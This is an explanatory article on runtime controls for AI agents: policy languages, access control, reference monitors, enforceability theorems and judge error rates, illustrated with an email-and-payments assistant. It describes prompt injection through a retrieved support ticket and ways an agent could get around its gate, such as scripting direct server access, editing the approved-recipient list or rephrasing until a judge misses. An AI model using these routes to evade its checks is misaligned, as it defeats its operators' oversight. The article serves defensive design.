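# Policy languages, access control and runtime verification for AI agents, and their relation to runtime assurance

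## Four ways to constrain an AI agent while it runs

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can search a mailbox, send a message, move money or run a command. The person or organisation it acts for usually wants to limit what it does. Four areas of computer science offer ways to set such limits while the agent runs: policy languages, access control, runtime verification and runtime assurance. Each deals with a different part of the problem, but a product that supplies one can easily be mistaken for one that supplies all four.

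### From a request to a tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer surrounds it with ordinary software, called the host. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact. The host gives the model a list of tools and their definitions. The model outputs a structured call that names one tool and supplies its arguments. The host executes the call and returns the result to the model, where it may influence the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent responds with searches, retrievals and a write to local storage, in a sequence that nobody specified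 beforehand.

A tool call is a request by the agent that makes something happen outside the model. This includes reading as well as writing, since whatever a tool returns becomes input to the model's next choice. The trace is the ordered record of events and actions in a run so far. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) report in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that traces range from a handful of steps to thousands, and that the same agent may take a different route through the same task on its next run. A reviewer's approval of one trace therefore doesn't extend to later runs.

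This arrangement is useful because a program can still intervene after the model makes a call, before the host executes it and the money moves.

### What an instruction in the prompt does

The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell it the limit. A developer can add an instruction to the prompt, such as never to email customer data without approval, which makes the model less likely to propose such an email. If the model proposes one anyway, the host sends it, because the host does not enforce the instruction. Kaptein and colleagues describe a prompt as shifting the probability distribution over possible traces towards better ones without removing any of the bad ones. Training has the same limitation. Christodorescu and colleagues note that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that depends on the inputs and the context. A check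 that gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time still fails 1 per cent of the time, and attackers look for those failures.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, so that the model follows them as though the user had given them. The attacker does not need access to the agent, because they can put the text in an email, web page or support ticket that a tool later retrieves.

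In one scenario from Kaptein and colleagues' paper, a customer-service agent retrieves a ticket containing injected instructions and then discloses account data. Retrieving tickets and answering queries are both normal for such an agent. Developers also can't simply stop models from taking instructions from retrieved text. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a tool's documentation is also outside text that changes what the agent does, and the agent could not use the tool without it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the model should be treated as unreliable in any question of permission, so its output can inform the decision to allow an action, but someone or something else has to make that decision.

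Under this view, prompts are still somewhat useful because they reduce the number of bad proposals that the later checks have to catch. But someone who needs to determine whether an agent *can* do a certain thing can't rely on its prompt.

### An assistant with three rules

A small example makes the four approaches easier to compare. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant that sends email and makes payments for a user, and the version here keeps his three rules in plain words:

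- The personal-data rule: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- The payment-cap rule: never pay one recipient more than a fixed amount in a day.
- The revocation rule: once the user revokes access, send nothing further.

The three rules look alike on paper but need quite different machinery. A program enforcing the revocation rule has to remember a single event. One enforcing the payment cap has to keep a running total for every recipient and measure each day with a clock that the agent cannot influence. The personal-data rule is harder to enforce. A program can look up whether an address is on a list, but whether a message contains personal data depends on its meaning, so the program needs a judge, which is a fallible classifier and often a language model. All three rules are safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many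 steps and no later step can undo it.

Ray places a gate between the assistant and its tools. A gate is a component that can stop or change an action before it takes effect. Ray's gate can allow an action, block it or replace it with another. It has to do this before the action takes effect because a sent email can't be recalled.

### One payment, four questions

Suppose the cap is $1,000. The assistant paid a supplier $700 this morning, the user has not revoked anything, and the model now proposes to pay the same supplier another $400.

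A policy is a set of rules saying which actions or traces are allowed, forbidden or required, and a policy language is a formal notation for writing one so that a program can evaluate it. The question it answers is what, exactly, the rule is. In an invented notation, the payment cap might read:

```
forbid transfer(to, amount)
  when paid_today(to) + amount > 1000
```

The sum comes to 1,100, so the rule forbids the payment. Writing the rule this way forces decisions that the English sentence let its author skip. For example, this version allows a total of exactly $1,000. Someone still has to decide whether `paid_today` includes payments pending at the bank and which time zone sets midnight. The notation doesn't block payments by itself, but it gives a program a definite rule to evaluate.

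Access control determines whether a principal may perform an operation on a resource. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts in deciding a request. The user may pay from this account and has let the assistant use the transfer tool, so access control allows the $400 payment, just as it allowed the $700 one and would allow a tenth. Kaptein and colleagues express this limitation with a function $\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma)$, which returns the probability that a step violates a policy, given the agent's identity $A$, its trace so far $P$, the proposed step $s^*$ and a record $\Sigma$ shared across the organisation's agents. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only $A$ and the type of the proposed step, and returns 0 or 1. They say this description fits most implementations but not all, and their paper is conceptual, with no experiments. An administrator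 could supply today's total to an access-control system as one more fact about the request, and the system would then refuse the $400. However, another component would have to compute that total correctly and protect it, which ordinary permissions don't do.

Runtime verification supplies that component: a monitor, which reads the trace of an actual run and checks whether the run, up to and including the current step, meets a formal specification. The monitor has the $700 on record, adds the $400 and reports a violation. Verification in the strict sense ends with that report. A monitor that reads the logs a day later gives an equally correct verdict, but the supplier has already been paid. Acting on the verdict in time is runtime enforcement, which Ray treats as a separate discipline. An organisation that rents an agent from another firm may receive logs but have no point at which to intercept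 a call, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that it can then only check after the fact.

Different fields use the term "runtime assurance" differently. Here it means an architecture in which a trusted mechanism overrides an untrusted controller, with evidence that the whole system stays safe. The trusted mechanism needs a fallback, the simpler behaviour that takes over after a refusal. If the gate refuses the assistant's payment, the fallback might be to hold the payment and notify the user. This is usually harmless, but if the invoice is due today it may cost the user a penalty, so someone has to argue that the fallback is acceptable. The refusal can also change what the model does next. It may propose $300 instead, which the rule permits, or it may send the remaining $100 to a second account of the same supplier, which the rule as written also permits. Ray makes the general statistical point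 that once blocking affects later proposals, data from runs without the gate may not describe how the system behaves with it.

### The reference monitor

All of these answers assume that the payment could not bypass the check. The standard account of what that requires is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel advising the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine who could write and run programs on it. It proposed the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table whose rows are users and programs, whose columns are the things they may access, and whose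 cells hold permissions such as read, write or execute. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credits the underlying ideas to Lampson and to Graham and Denning. An AI agent poses much the same problem, because it too runs with a user's authority and the user cannot vouch for what it will try to do.

The study sets three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. The system must invoke it for every action, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Security engineers now call the first requirement complete mediation. Anderson adds that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Without the third requirement, there is no basis for certification. According to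 the study, attacking the system is no substitute for complete analysis and testing, because a failed attack doesn't show whether the system is secure.

The Honeywell 635, a commercial system of the day, shows how the demands work together. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, the program called on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. Treating GCOS III itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the demands either, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded.

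The email and payments assistant can be judged by the same three demands, and it is most likely to fail complete mediation. If the assistant can also run code, the model may write a script that contacts the mail server directly, bypassing the gate around the email tool. Kaptein and colleagues raise this case and leave complete enforcement against such agents as an open problem. One partial remedy is to give the mail and bank credentials only to the gate, so that a script cannot log in. Rules about tool calls are also hard to apply to agents that operate a web browser by clicks and keystrokes, because a rule about `transfer(to, amount)` does not match a click on a payment button. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages between browser and website, where the action behind the click can be identified.

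Developers often build checks into the agent's own code. Kaptein and colleagues class these checks as self-regulation, because an agent that can write code could in principle write code to bypass them. The data the rules rely on needs the same protection as the code, because an assistant with permission to edit the file of approved recipients can defeat the personal-data rule without altering the gate.

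The three rules need checkers of different sizes. The payment cap takes an addition and a comparison, and the revocation rule takes a single stored fact, so a competent reviewer could check both in an afternoon. The personal-data rule relies on a language model as its judge, and nobody can analyse a language model completely. Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences on such a base are a challenging and perhaps impossible aim. An honest description of the assistant would therefore claim a guarantee for the cap and for revocation, as long as the clock and the records are sound, but only an error rate for personal data.

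The reference monitor also depends on assumptions that Anderson lists: user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. User identification matters here because the revocation rule is only as reliable as the assistant's ability to tell whether the person revoking or restoring access is the user.

### Deciding and enforcing

A gate decides whether to allow a request and enforces that decision, and practitioners usually give these two jobs to separate components. The *Glossary* of NIST, the United States standards agency, defines the policy decision point as the component that computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and the policy enforcement point as the component that enforces those decisions when a request comes in. OASIS (2013), a standards consortium, uses the same two components in its specification of XACML, a policy language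 for access control. Both sources also describe a policy information point, which supplies facts needed for the decision.

For the $400 payment, the enforcement point wraps the transfer tool. It holds the model's call and sends the decision point the agent's identity, the operation, the recipient and the amount. The decision point gets the day's total from an information point, evaluates the rules and returns a denial. The enforcement point then returns an error message to the model instead of sending the call to the bank.

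One reason for the split is administrative. OASIS describes large enterprises where each mail system and network gateway has its own configuration, which makes policy changes expensive and unreliable, and few people can see the whole policy. With a shared decision point, the company can lower the payment cap once for every agent it runs. The split also makes it easier to work out what went wrong after an incident. For example, the decision point's policy can be correct, but the agent's developer may have made the call to it optional, so the agent can skip it. Kaptein and colleagues call this voluntary compliance and argue that it provides no verifiable guarantee.

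An XACML decision point can return four results: permit, deny, "not applicable" and "indeterminate". The last can arise when the decision point cannot obtain a fact, for instance because the service that keeps the totals is down. The enforcement point needs a fixed response for that case, and for payments the sensible one is to refuse. The gate also has to reserve or record one payment before it decides on the next. Otherwise, if the model proposes two payments of $300 at the same moment, the decision point could evaluate both against the morning's $700. Each would bring the total to exactly $1,000 and pass, and the supplier would end the day with $1,300.

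## Deciding which rules a runtime check can enforce

A gate cannot enforce some rules even if it has access to every tool call and to accurate records. Whoever writes an agent's rules needs to know which ones these are before the agent is in use, because the remedy is often to reword the rule or redesign a tool, and neither is easy afterward.

### Bad prefixes

A rule divides complete runs, which may be infinite, into allowed and forbidden ones. A finite trace is a bad prefix if every continuation of it is forbidden. The rule is a safety property if every forbidden run begins with a bad prefix.

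Under the $1,000 payment cap, a payment of $700 followed by one of $400 to the same supplier on the same day is a bad prefix, because the assistant has then paid $1,100 whatever it does next. The rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, where confirming is a separate action that comes after paying, has no bad prefix, so it is not a safety property. Even after a month without a confirmation, the assistant may still confirm tomorrow. Only a run in which the confirmation never comes breaks the rule. Real runs do end, but an assistant may work for months with no set finish, and the gate has to decide about the payment today.

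### Monitors that can only halt a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider concludes that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and halting the program before a step that would break the rule. Such a mechanism observes only one run, so each run must satisfy or break the rule on its own. This excludes exact rules about information flow, since whether a value leaks depends partly on what the program would have output in other runs. The mechanism also can't observe future steps. It has to reject a trace that breaks the rule now even if a later step would repair it, because the program might stop before the repair. Finally, it has to reject any forbidden run after finitely many steps.

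One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. A monitor for it needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send in the second state. In another example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. A rule guaranteeing eventual delivery would have no bad prefixes, because the seller could always still deliver later.

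Not every safety property can be enforced in this way. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule has bad prefixes, but a monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. Similarly, the gate cannot enforce a rule that the assistant must confirm each payment within an hour, because it can refuse other actions while the hour runs out but cannot make the assistant confirm. It can enforce a limit of twenty actions by refusing the twentieth unless it is the confirmation, though the assistant may then be stuck with the payment unconfirmed.

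Schneider's result assumes that the monitor has enough memory for the rule, can stop the program, and receives a correct and complete record of the program's steps that the program cannot falsify. The last assumption also requires the rule to define its terms completely. For example, "send" has to cover every way of sending a message, including any that the rule's author forgot.

Under these assumptions, several monitors running together enforce all of their rules, so a developer can build and review the payment cap and the revocation rule separately.

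### Holding actions back

A monitor could satisfy the confirmation rule by blocking every payment. To exclude such solutions, researchers ask that a monitor be transparent as well as sound. A sound monitor outputs only runs that obey the rule, and a transparent one leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged.

A more powerful monitor can meet both demands for the confirmation rule. In *Edit automata* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. They first analysed programs that always terminate, then extended the analysis to endless runs in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). When the program tries to pay, the edit automaton holds the payment back and lets the program continue as if it had gone through. If the program then confirms, the automaton releases the payment followed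 by the confirmation. Otherwise, it never releases the payment. Database transactions work similarly, with changes taking effect only once the whole transaction is complete.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce what they call a renewal property, provided that a program can decide whether a finite trace satisfies it and that the empty trace does. A renewal property allows an infinite trace exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes satisfy the property. Every safety property is a renewal property. So is the confirmation rule, as long as one confirmation covers all earlier payments, because the trace then satisfies the rule after each confirmation.

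If each payment needs its own confirmation, the result no longer applies. Suppose the program always makes a new payment before confirming the previous one. It eventually confirms every payment, but one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton can never release everything it holds. Ligatti and colleagues show this with resources that a program opens and must eventually close. Their analysis requires the released sequence to match the proposed one exactly, so the automaton can't reorder the payments to avoid this.

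Suppression also requires that the program can carry on as if the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor can't hold back a message until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because no reply comes unless the message is sent. An agent's tool calls often have the same problem, because the model chooses its next step after reading the result.

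### Gates in front of irreversible actions

Ray's preprint of July 2026 takes up the case where holding back is impossible, because the gate has to settle each action before it takes effect. He also applies transparency at every step: if the proposed run obeys the rule, the gate must let each action through unchanged when the agent proposes it. For any rule that allows at least one run, he proves that

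$$\text{the gate can enforce } P \iff P \text{ is a safety property and the gate's memory can recognise its good prefixes.}$$

"Memory" here means an automaton with a finite set of control states, a fixed number of registers for data such as a user's name, and counters that it can keep separately for each recipient. If a rule depends on a fact outside the trace, the theorem assumes that fact is reported correctly.

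One direction of the proof constructs a gate from the automaton that recognises the good prefixes. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and refuses any action that would turn the trace into a bad prefix. The trace therefore never contains a bad prefix, which makes the gate sound. The gate is also transparent, because a run that obeys the rule has no bad prefixes, so the gate never interferes with it.

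Conversely, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden run $x$ has no bad prefix, so for every $n$ there is an allowed run with the same first $n$ actions as $x$. If the agent proposes $x$ one action at a time, the gate's input so far always matches that of some allowed run. Transparency requires the gate to let the action through in that allowed run, so it must do the same in $x$. The gate therefore lets through all of $x$ and is not sound, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces the rule. Any rule that a gate enforces must therefore be a safety property. The gate must also have enough memory to recognise good prefixes, because when run on a finite trace, it refuses nothing exactly when the trace is a good prefix.

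For example, the confirmation rule allows the run "pay, confirm", so a transparent gate has to let the payment through. If the agent then never confirms, the money has already gone and the rule is broken. An edit automaton avoids this problem by delaying the payment, which Ray's gate cannot do. Making the gate random doesn't help, because transparency would still require it to allow each of these actions with probability one.

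A developer who needs something close to the confirmation rule can require a confirmation before each payment. This is a safety property, and a runtime check can enforce it with one bit per pending payment. Alternatively, the developer can split the payment tool into one call that prepares a payment and another that releases it. Preparing a payment has no outside effect, so the check can hold the payment back without deceiving the agent.

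Replacing an action instead of blocking it can make a refusal less disruptive, but it does not increase the range of enforceable rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that searches for an edit to the agent's call that preserves the user's intent. The system also proves that the edited call is admissible. For the $400 payment, an edit could lower the amount to $300, which the cap allows. Determining whether the user wants a partial payment is harder than checking that it is within the cap.

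The theorem assumes that a refusal has no outside effect, so it leaves out delays, retries and the penalty on an unpaid invoice. It also assumes that only the agent's actions can break the rule. Suppose an account holds $600, the bank will collect $500 in rent on Friday, and the rule is that the account must never be overdrawn. A $200 payment on Wednesday doesn't break the rule, but the rent then overdraws the account, and a gate on the assistant can't stop the bank from collecting it. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about systems that learn to act in a physical environment, where intervening only when the trace is about to break the specification may be too late. The enforcers it surveys use a model of the environment to rule out actions that would make a later violation unavoidable.

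### What the three rules need

Of the assistant's three rules, revocation needs the least memory, a single bit that the gate sets when the user revokes access.

For the payment cap, the gate keeps a counter for each pair of recipient and day. When the assistant proposes to pay an amount $v$ to recipient $k$ on day $w$, the gate checks whether

$$\text{spent}_{k,w} + v \le c$$

where $c$ is the cap. If so, it allows the payment and adds $v$ to the counter. A new day creates a new pair whose counter starts at zero, so the gate never has to reset anything. The theorem covers the counting and takes the date on trust. The number of counters grows with the number of recipients, but this is rarely a practical difficulty.

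The theorem would give a guarantee for the personal-data rule if the gate had an infallible oracle for whether a message contains personal data. It gives no guarantee if the gate relies on a fallible judge instead, even with more memory.

### Checking a rule set before using it

An enforceable rule can still contain a mistake. A basic test is to check whether the rule set can ever block anything, because a typo can make a condition impossible to satisfy, and the rules will then look fine but do nothing.

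Ray proves that for some policy languages no program can answer this question for every rule set. A language with two counters is enough, if rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero, because such counters can simulate any computer program. For any program, one can then write a rule set that blocks something exactly when that program halts. A checker that worked for every rule set could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible. A gate can still enforce these rules, since at each step it only has to update the counters and check the result.

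The payment cap avoids the problem because its counters only go up, each comparison is with a fixed number, and each recipient's total is separate from the others. Once a total exceeds the cap, its exact size no longer matters, so a checker needs to distinguish only finitely many values. It can also check just one recipient, because if a sequence of actions breaks a recipient's cap, the payments to that recipient alone would break it too. Ray shows that a checker for such rules needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, although it may take a very long time.

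Small changes can take a rule outside this class. A daily cap falls outside it if refunds reduce the day's total, because the counter can then go down. So does a rule that supplier A may never receive more than supplier B, because it compares two totals. Ray's guarantee doesn't cover such rules, though they may still be checkable. A rule's author who wants automatic checking therefore has a reason to keep refunds out of the cap, even if the assistant then sometimes refuses a payment that the user would have accepted.

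### False blocks and misses

A gate that relies on a judge makes two kinds of error. A false block stops an allowed action, and a miss lets a forbidden one through. Suppose a judge sorts emails to unapproved recipients into high, medium and low risk, with these invented frequencies:

| Judge's output | Emails with personal data | Emails without |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 15% |
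| Low | 5% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only high-risk emails, it misses 30 per cent of the emails that contain personal data and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of those that don't. If it blocks medium-risk emails too, it misses 5 per cent and wrongly blocks 20 per cent. If it blocks a random half of the medium-risk emails, it misses 17.5 per cent and wrongly blocks 12.5 per cent. The gate would have to block every email to avoid missing any that contain personal data.

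No other way of using these outputs does better. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best rule blocks outputs in descending order of how often they occur with forbidden actions relative to allowed ones. Here the ratios are 14 for high, about 1.7 for medium and 0.06 for low. Adding software around the judge, such as more thresholds or a vote over repeated readings of its output, cannot do better, because it still turns one of three outputs into a decision to block or allow, and the lemma covers every such rule.

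Ray states the result for any information that the gate has before it acts, so the limit depends on what that information includes. A second model that reads the email itself has more information than the first model's output contains, so the pair may beat the table. Adding more models that read only the email cannot overcome the limit set by its text. That requires new facts, such as where the text came from. Additional facts never worsen the best attainable trade-off, because the gate can ignore them, but they may not improve it, and a particular judge may use them badly.

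Small miss rates add up over a long run. If a judge misses each forbidden action independently with probability $\beta$, and the agent proposes $H$ of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-\beta)^H.$$

If a check misses 1 per cent of forbidden proposals and an agent makes fifty of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39 per cent. If the agent makes fifty proposals and only a tenth are forbidden on average, the chance is about 5 per cent. Both figures assume that misses are independent, which is false if the agent keeps rephrasing the same email until one version passes.

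Conformal risk control lets a developer choose the judge's threshold without knowing the true frequencies. It uses labelled examples of forbidden actions to set a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target. To keep the risk for a run of $H$ steps below $\delta$, Ray sets the target for each step at $\delta/H$. The steps need not be independent, but the examples must be exchangeable with the forbidden actions that the agent will propose in use, which roughly means that nobody could tell from their order which came from where. For a 5 per cent risk over twenty steps, the target is 0.25 per cent per step, and with fewer than 399 examples the method blocks everything. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over runs, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold.

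An attacker who can add text that the judge reads breaks the exchangeability assumption. If the added text can raise the miss rate by at most $\bar\eta$ at any threshold, the bound on the risk of an $H$-step run rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + H\bar\eta$. Over twenty steps, an increase of one percentage point per step adds twenty points to the bound. A developer can compensate with a stricter threshold, provided that $\bar\eta$ is smaller than $\delta/H$ and someone has established that no attack raises the miss rate by more than $\bar\eta$. Testing a few attacks shows only that $\bar\eta$ is at least as large as the biggest increase they caused.

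### When blocking changes what the agent does next

The table also assumes that the gate's decisions don't affect the emails it checks later. Developers often make the same assumption when they record an agent without a gate, apply a judge to the recordings and count the errors.

Ray constructs two agents for which this method must fail. Both run for two steps, and each agent's first proposal is forbidden with probability $q$. If that proposal goes ahead, the second is always allowed, so recordings of the two agents without a gate look identical. The agents differ only after a block, when agent A proposes something harmless and agent B makes a new proposal that is forbidden with probability $p$. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so a gate that must never miss a forbidden proposal has to block whenever one is possible.

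For agent A, the gate blocks only the first step, so the expected number of false blocks is $1-q$. For agent B, it has to block both steps, so the expected number is $(1-q)+(1-p)$. If both probabilities are one half, the gate is expected to make twice as many false blocks for B as for A. No analysis of the recordings can reveal this difference, however many there are, because both agents produce the same data.

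The example is artificial, but the reruns in Ray's experiments also contained attacks that succeeded only with the gate in place. A developer therefore has to run the agent with the gate, or have a model of how the agent responds to refusals. Given a finite model, Ray shows how to compute the best gate exactly. This gate weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false block, and accounts for what is likely to follow each decision. It may need to keep a record of its own refusals. In a two-step model with a 5 per cent limit on risk, a gate that records the score of the proposal it blocked makes 0.55 false blocks per run on average, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step.

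## Writing the rules in a policy language

Developers can write enforceable rules in a dedicated policy language, keep them in files separate from the application's code, and have the application call an engine to decide each request. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons not to write the rules directly into the code instead. Programmers easily drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly, auditors have to read the application's code to find out who may do what, and every change to the rules requires changing the program.

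### XACML, Rego and Cedar

XACML, Rego and Cedar are three widely known policy languages. Their designers mostly had human users of ordinary software in mind, but an agent's tool call, like a user's click in a web application, is a request that the system must allow or deny.

XACML is the oldest of the three. The approved standard is OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017). Drafts from February 2026 move its core into a language that doesn't depend on XML, defined in OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026). In that draft, a rule has an effect (permit or deny), a condition and optional notices for the enforcement point. A policy groups rules and names a combining algorithm, which settles conflicts between them. Suppose one rule permits payments to suppliers and another denies payments above the daily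 cap. The "deny-overrides" algorithm blocks the $400 payment, "permit-overrides" allows it, and under "first-applicable" the outcome depends on which rule comes first. A reviewer therefore can't tell what a set of XACML rules does without knowing the algorithm.

If no XACML rule applies, the answer may be "not applicable". Policy writers can avoid this by choosing "deny-unless-permit", which returns only permit or deny, according to *Combining algorithm*, Axiomatics' guide for users of its authorization software.

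Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. A Rego rule defines a value. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* gives the example `p if q["prod"]`, which makes `p` true if the set `q` contains "prod". If nothing makes a value true, the engine reports it as undefined, so authors commonly add the line `default allow := false`. `allow` is just a name, because Rego has no built-in permission or prohibition. An author who wants the cap to override a general permission has to write that into the rule, for example as `allow if { permitted; not over_cap }`. Authors have a lot of freedom, but a reviewer has to work out the order of precedence separately for each policy.

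Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) develops, fixes these choices in the language. A Cedar policy has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that says which principals, actions and resources it covers, and optional conditions. The engine denies any request that no `permit` policy matches, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit` policy. The order of the policies makes no difference. A reviewer can therefore read a `forbid` policy on its own and know that no other policy, including any added later, will override it.

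### The payment cap in Cedar

In Cedar, the assistant's permission to pay and the cap on its payments could look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant",
        action == Action::"transfer", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.paid_today + context.amount > 1000 };
```

For the $400 payment, both policies match, the `forbid` wins and the engine denies the request.

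The engine doesn't store past payments, such as the morning's $700. `context` is a record that the application sends with each request, so the application has to look up what the assistant has paid this recipient today, put the total in the record, and update its books when a payment goes through. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for its agent platform AgentCore, conditions can refer to the tool's parameters and to the caller's access token. The payment amount can safely come from a tool parameter, because the tool will pay whatever amount the gate has checked. If the running total were also a parameter, the model would fill it in, and an injected instruction could make the model write zero. A total stored in the token would be out of date after the next payment, so the total has to come from a ledger that the agent can't write to.

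The policy also has a less obvious weakness. If the ledger is down and the application sends no total, the condition in the `forbid` policy produces an error, and the engine skips any policy that does so. Only the `permit` policy is left, and the payment goes through. Cedar's documentation defends this design on the ground that an application with a hundred working policies might otherwise start refusing every request because of an error in the hundred-and-first. The engine does report the error, so the application can still choose to refuse. A more dependable fix is to rewrite the policy:

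```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
unless { context has paid_today &&
         context.paid_today + context.amount <= 1000 };
```

This version forbids the payment unless a total is present and leaves enough room under the cap, so a missing total leads to a refusal.

Cedar's validator can catch the mistake in the first version. It compares the policies with a schema, which lists the principal, resource and action types, as well as the data that comes with each request. If the schema marks `paid_today` as optional, the validator rejects any policy that reads it without first checking that it exists. If the schema marks it as required, the first version passes, and its safety depends on the application always sending a total.

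### Proving things about a policy

A validator finds malformed policies, but a well-formed policy can still do something its author didn't intend. To help find such mistakes, Cutler and colleagues translate Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. To check whether two sets of policies are equivalent, they have the solver search for a request that one set allows and the other denies.

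They illustrate this with a to-do list application. One policy lets every user create lists and see which lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. A developer merges the two into a single policy to tidy up. The solver then finds an intern who could see his own lists under the old policies but can't under the new one, because the exception for interns now covers both actions. If an author changed `> 1000` to `>= 1000` in the payment cap, the same method would find that the two versions differ when the total is exactly $1,000.

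The translation is sound and complete, so the solver reports a difference exactly when one exists, and it always reaches an answer. According to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier authorization language had a translation with all of these properties. In their example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The authors, most of whom worked at AWS, measured Cedar's engine as 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego's on three example applications with random inputs. They proved Cedar's main properties for a model of the language written in the proof assistant Lean, and used random testing to check that the Rust implementation behaves like the model.

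These proofs cover one request at a time. A solver can prove that the cap denies every payment for which `paid_today` plus `amount` exceeds 1,000, but not that the assistant's payments over a day stay within $1,000, because that also depends on the ledger. This restriction helps make Cedar analysable. A Cedar policy can't update a counter, so Ray's result that no program can check every rule set with two counters doesn't apply to Cedar. The component that updates the counter still has to be checked.

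### Duties and exceptions

Organisations also have rules that require an action or waive such a requirement. Suppose the company's accountant must receive an explanation of any payment above $500 by the end of the day, unless the accountant asked for the payment. The requirement to explain is an obligation, and the exception is a dispensation, which lifts an obligation in certain circumstances. Deontic policy languages, named after the logic of duty and permission, let an author write obligations and dispensations directly and state which rule prevails when two conflict.

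XACML has a simpler kind of obligation. The decision point can attach one to its answer, and the enforcement point must carry it out as it enforces the decision. For example, the decision point could permit the $700 payment and require the gate to email the accountant a standard notice. This works for duties that the gate can perform itself immediately. If the assistant has to write an explanation by the evening, some component must record that the duty is open, recognise when the assistant has fulfilled it, check whether the dispensation applies and respond if the deadline passes. A programmer has to build all of this around an XACML policy, whereas in a deontic policy the author can state it as part of the rule.

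Expressing an obligation still doesn't make it enforceable. As with the confirmation rule, a gate can only block further payments while an explanation is overdue.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a language specifically for agents. An AgentSpec rule names a trigger, one or more predicates to check and one or more enforcement actions. The payment cap might read:

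```
rule @daily_cap
trigger Transfer
check exceeds_daily_cap
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a common framework for agents. It checks each action before LangChain executes it. When the model proposes the $400 transfer, AgentSpec finds the rules triggered by that action and evaluates their predicates. If all of a rule's predicates are true, AgentSpec carries out the rule's enforcement action, which here is to ask the user whether to go ahead. It could also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or report the violation to the model and let it plan a correction, though this last option relies on the model again. Rules can also respond to a change in the environment, such as a car detecting a pedestrian, or to the end of a task.

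The rule is short because the check is in `exceeds_daily_cap`, a Python function that a developer or a language model has to write. The function receives the user's request and the run so far, so it could add up the payments in this run. To count payments from an earlier run or by another agent, it would need the same ledger as the Cedar policy.

AgentSpec also differs from Cedar in allowing any action that no rule matches, so the rule author has to foresee every dangerous action rather than every useful one. When several rules match, AgentSpec applies the enforcement actions of each, and its formal definition sets no order of precedence.

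Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. Their only baseline was the same agent without AgentSpec, and they don't name the language model behind the agents. For code execution they used RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and wrote rules from its descriptions of the risks. They report that AgentSpec stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe executions, but in their table the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. The share rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent turned out not to have written the faulty code requested. The rules did worst on side-channel vulnerabilities, flagging 3 of 25 programs. Acting as the user, the researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs and approved 58 as harmless. They ran no ordinary programming tasks, so the results don't show how often the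 rules would interrupt normal work.

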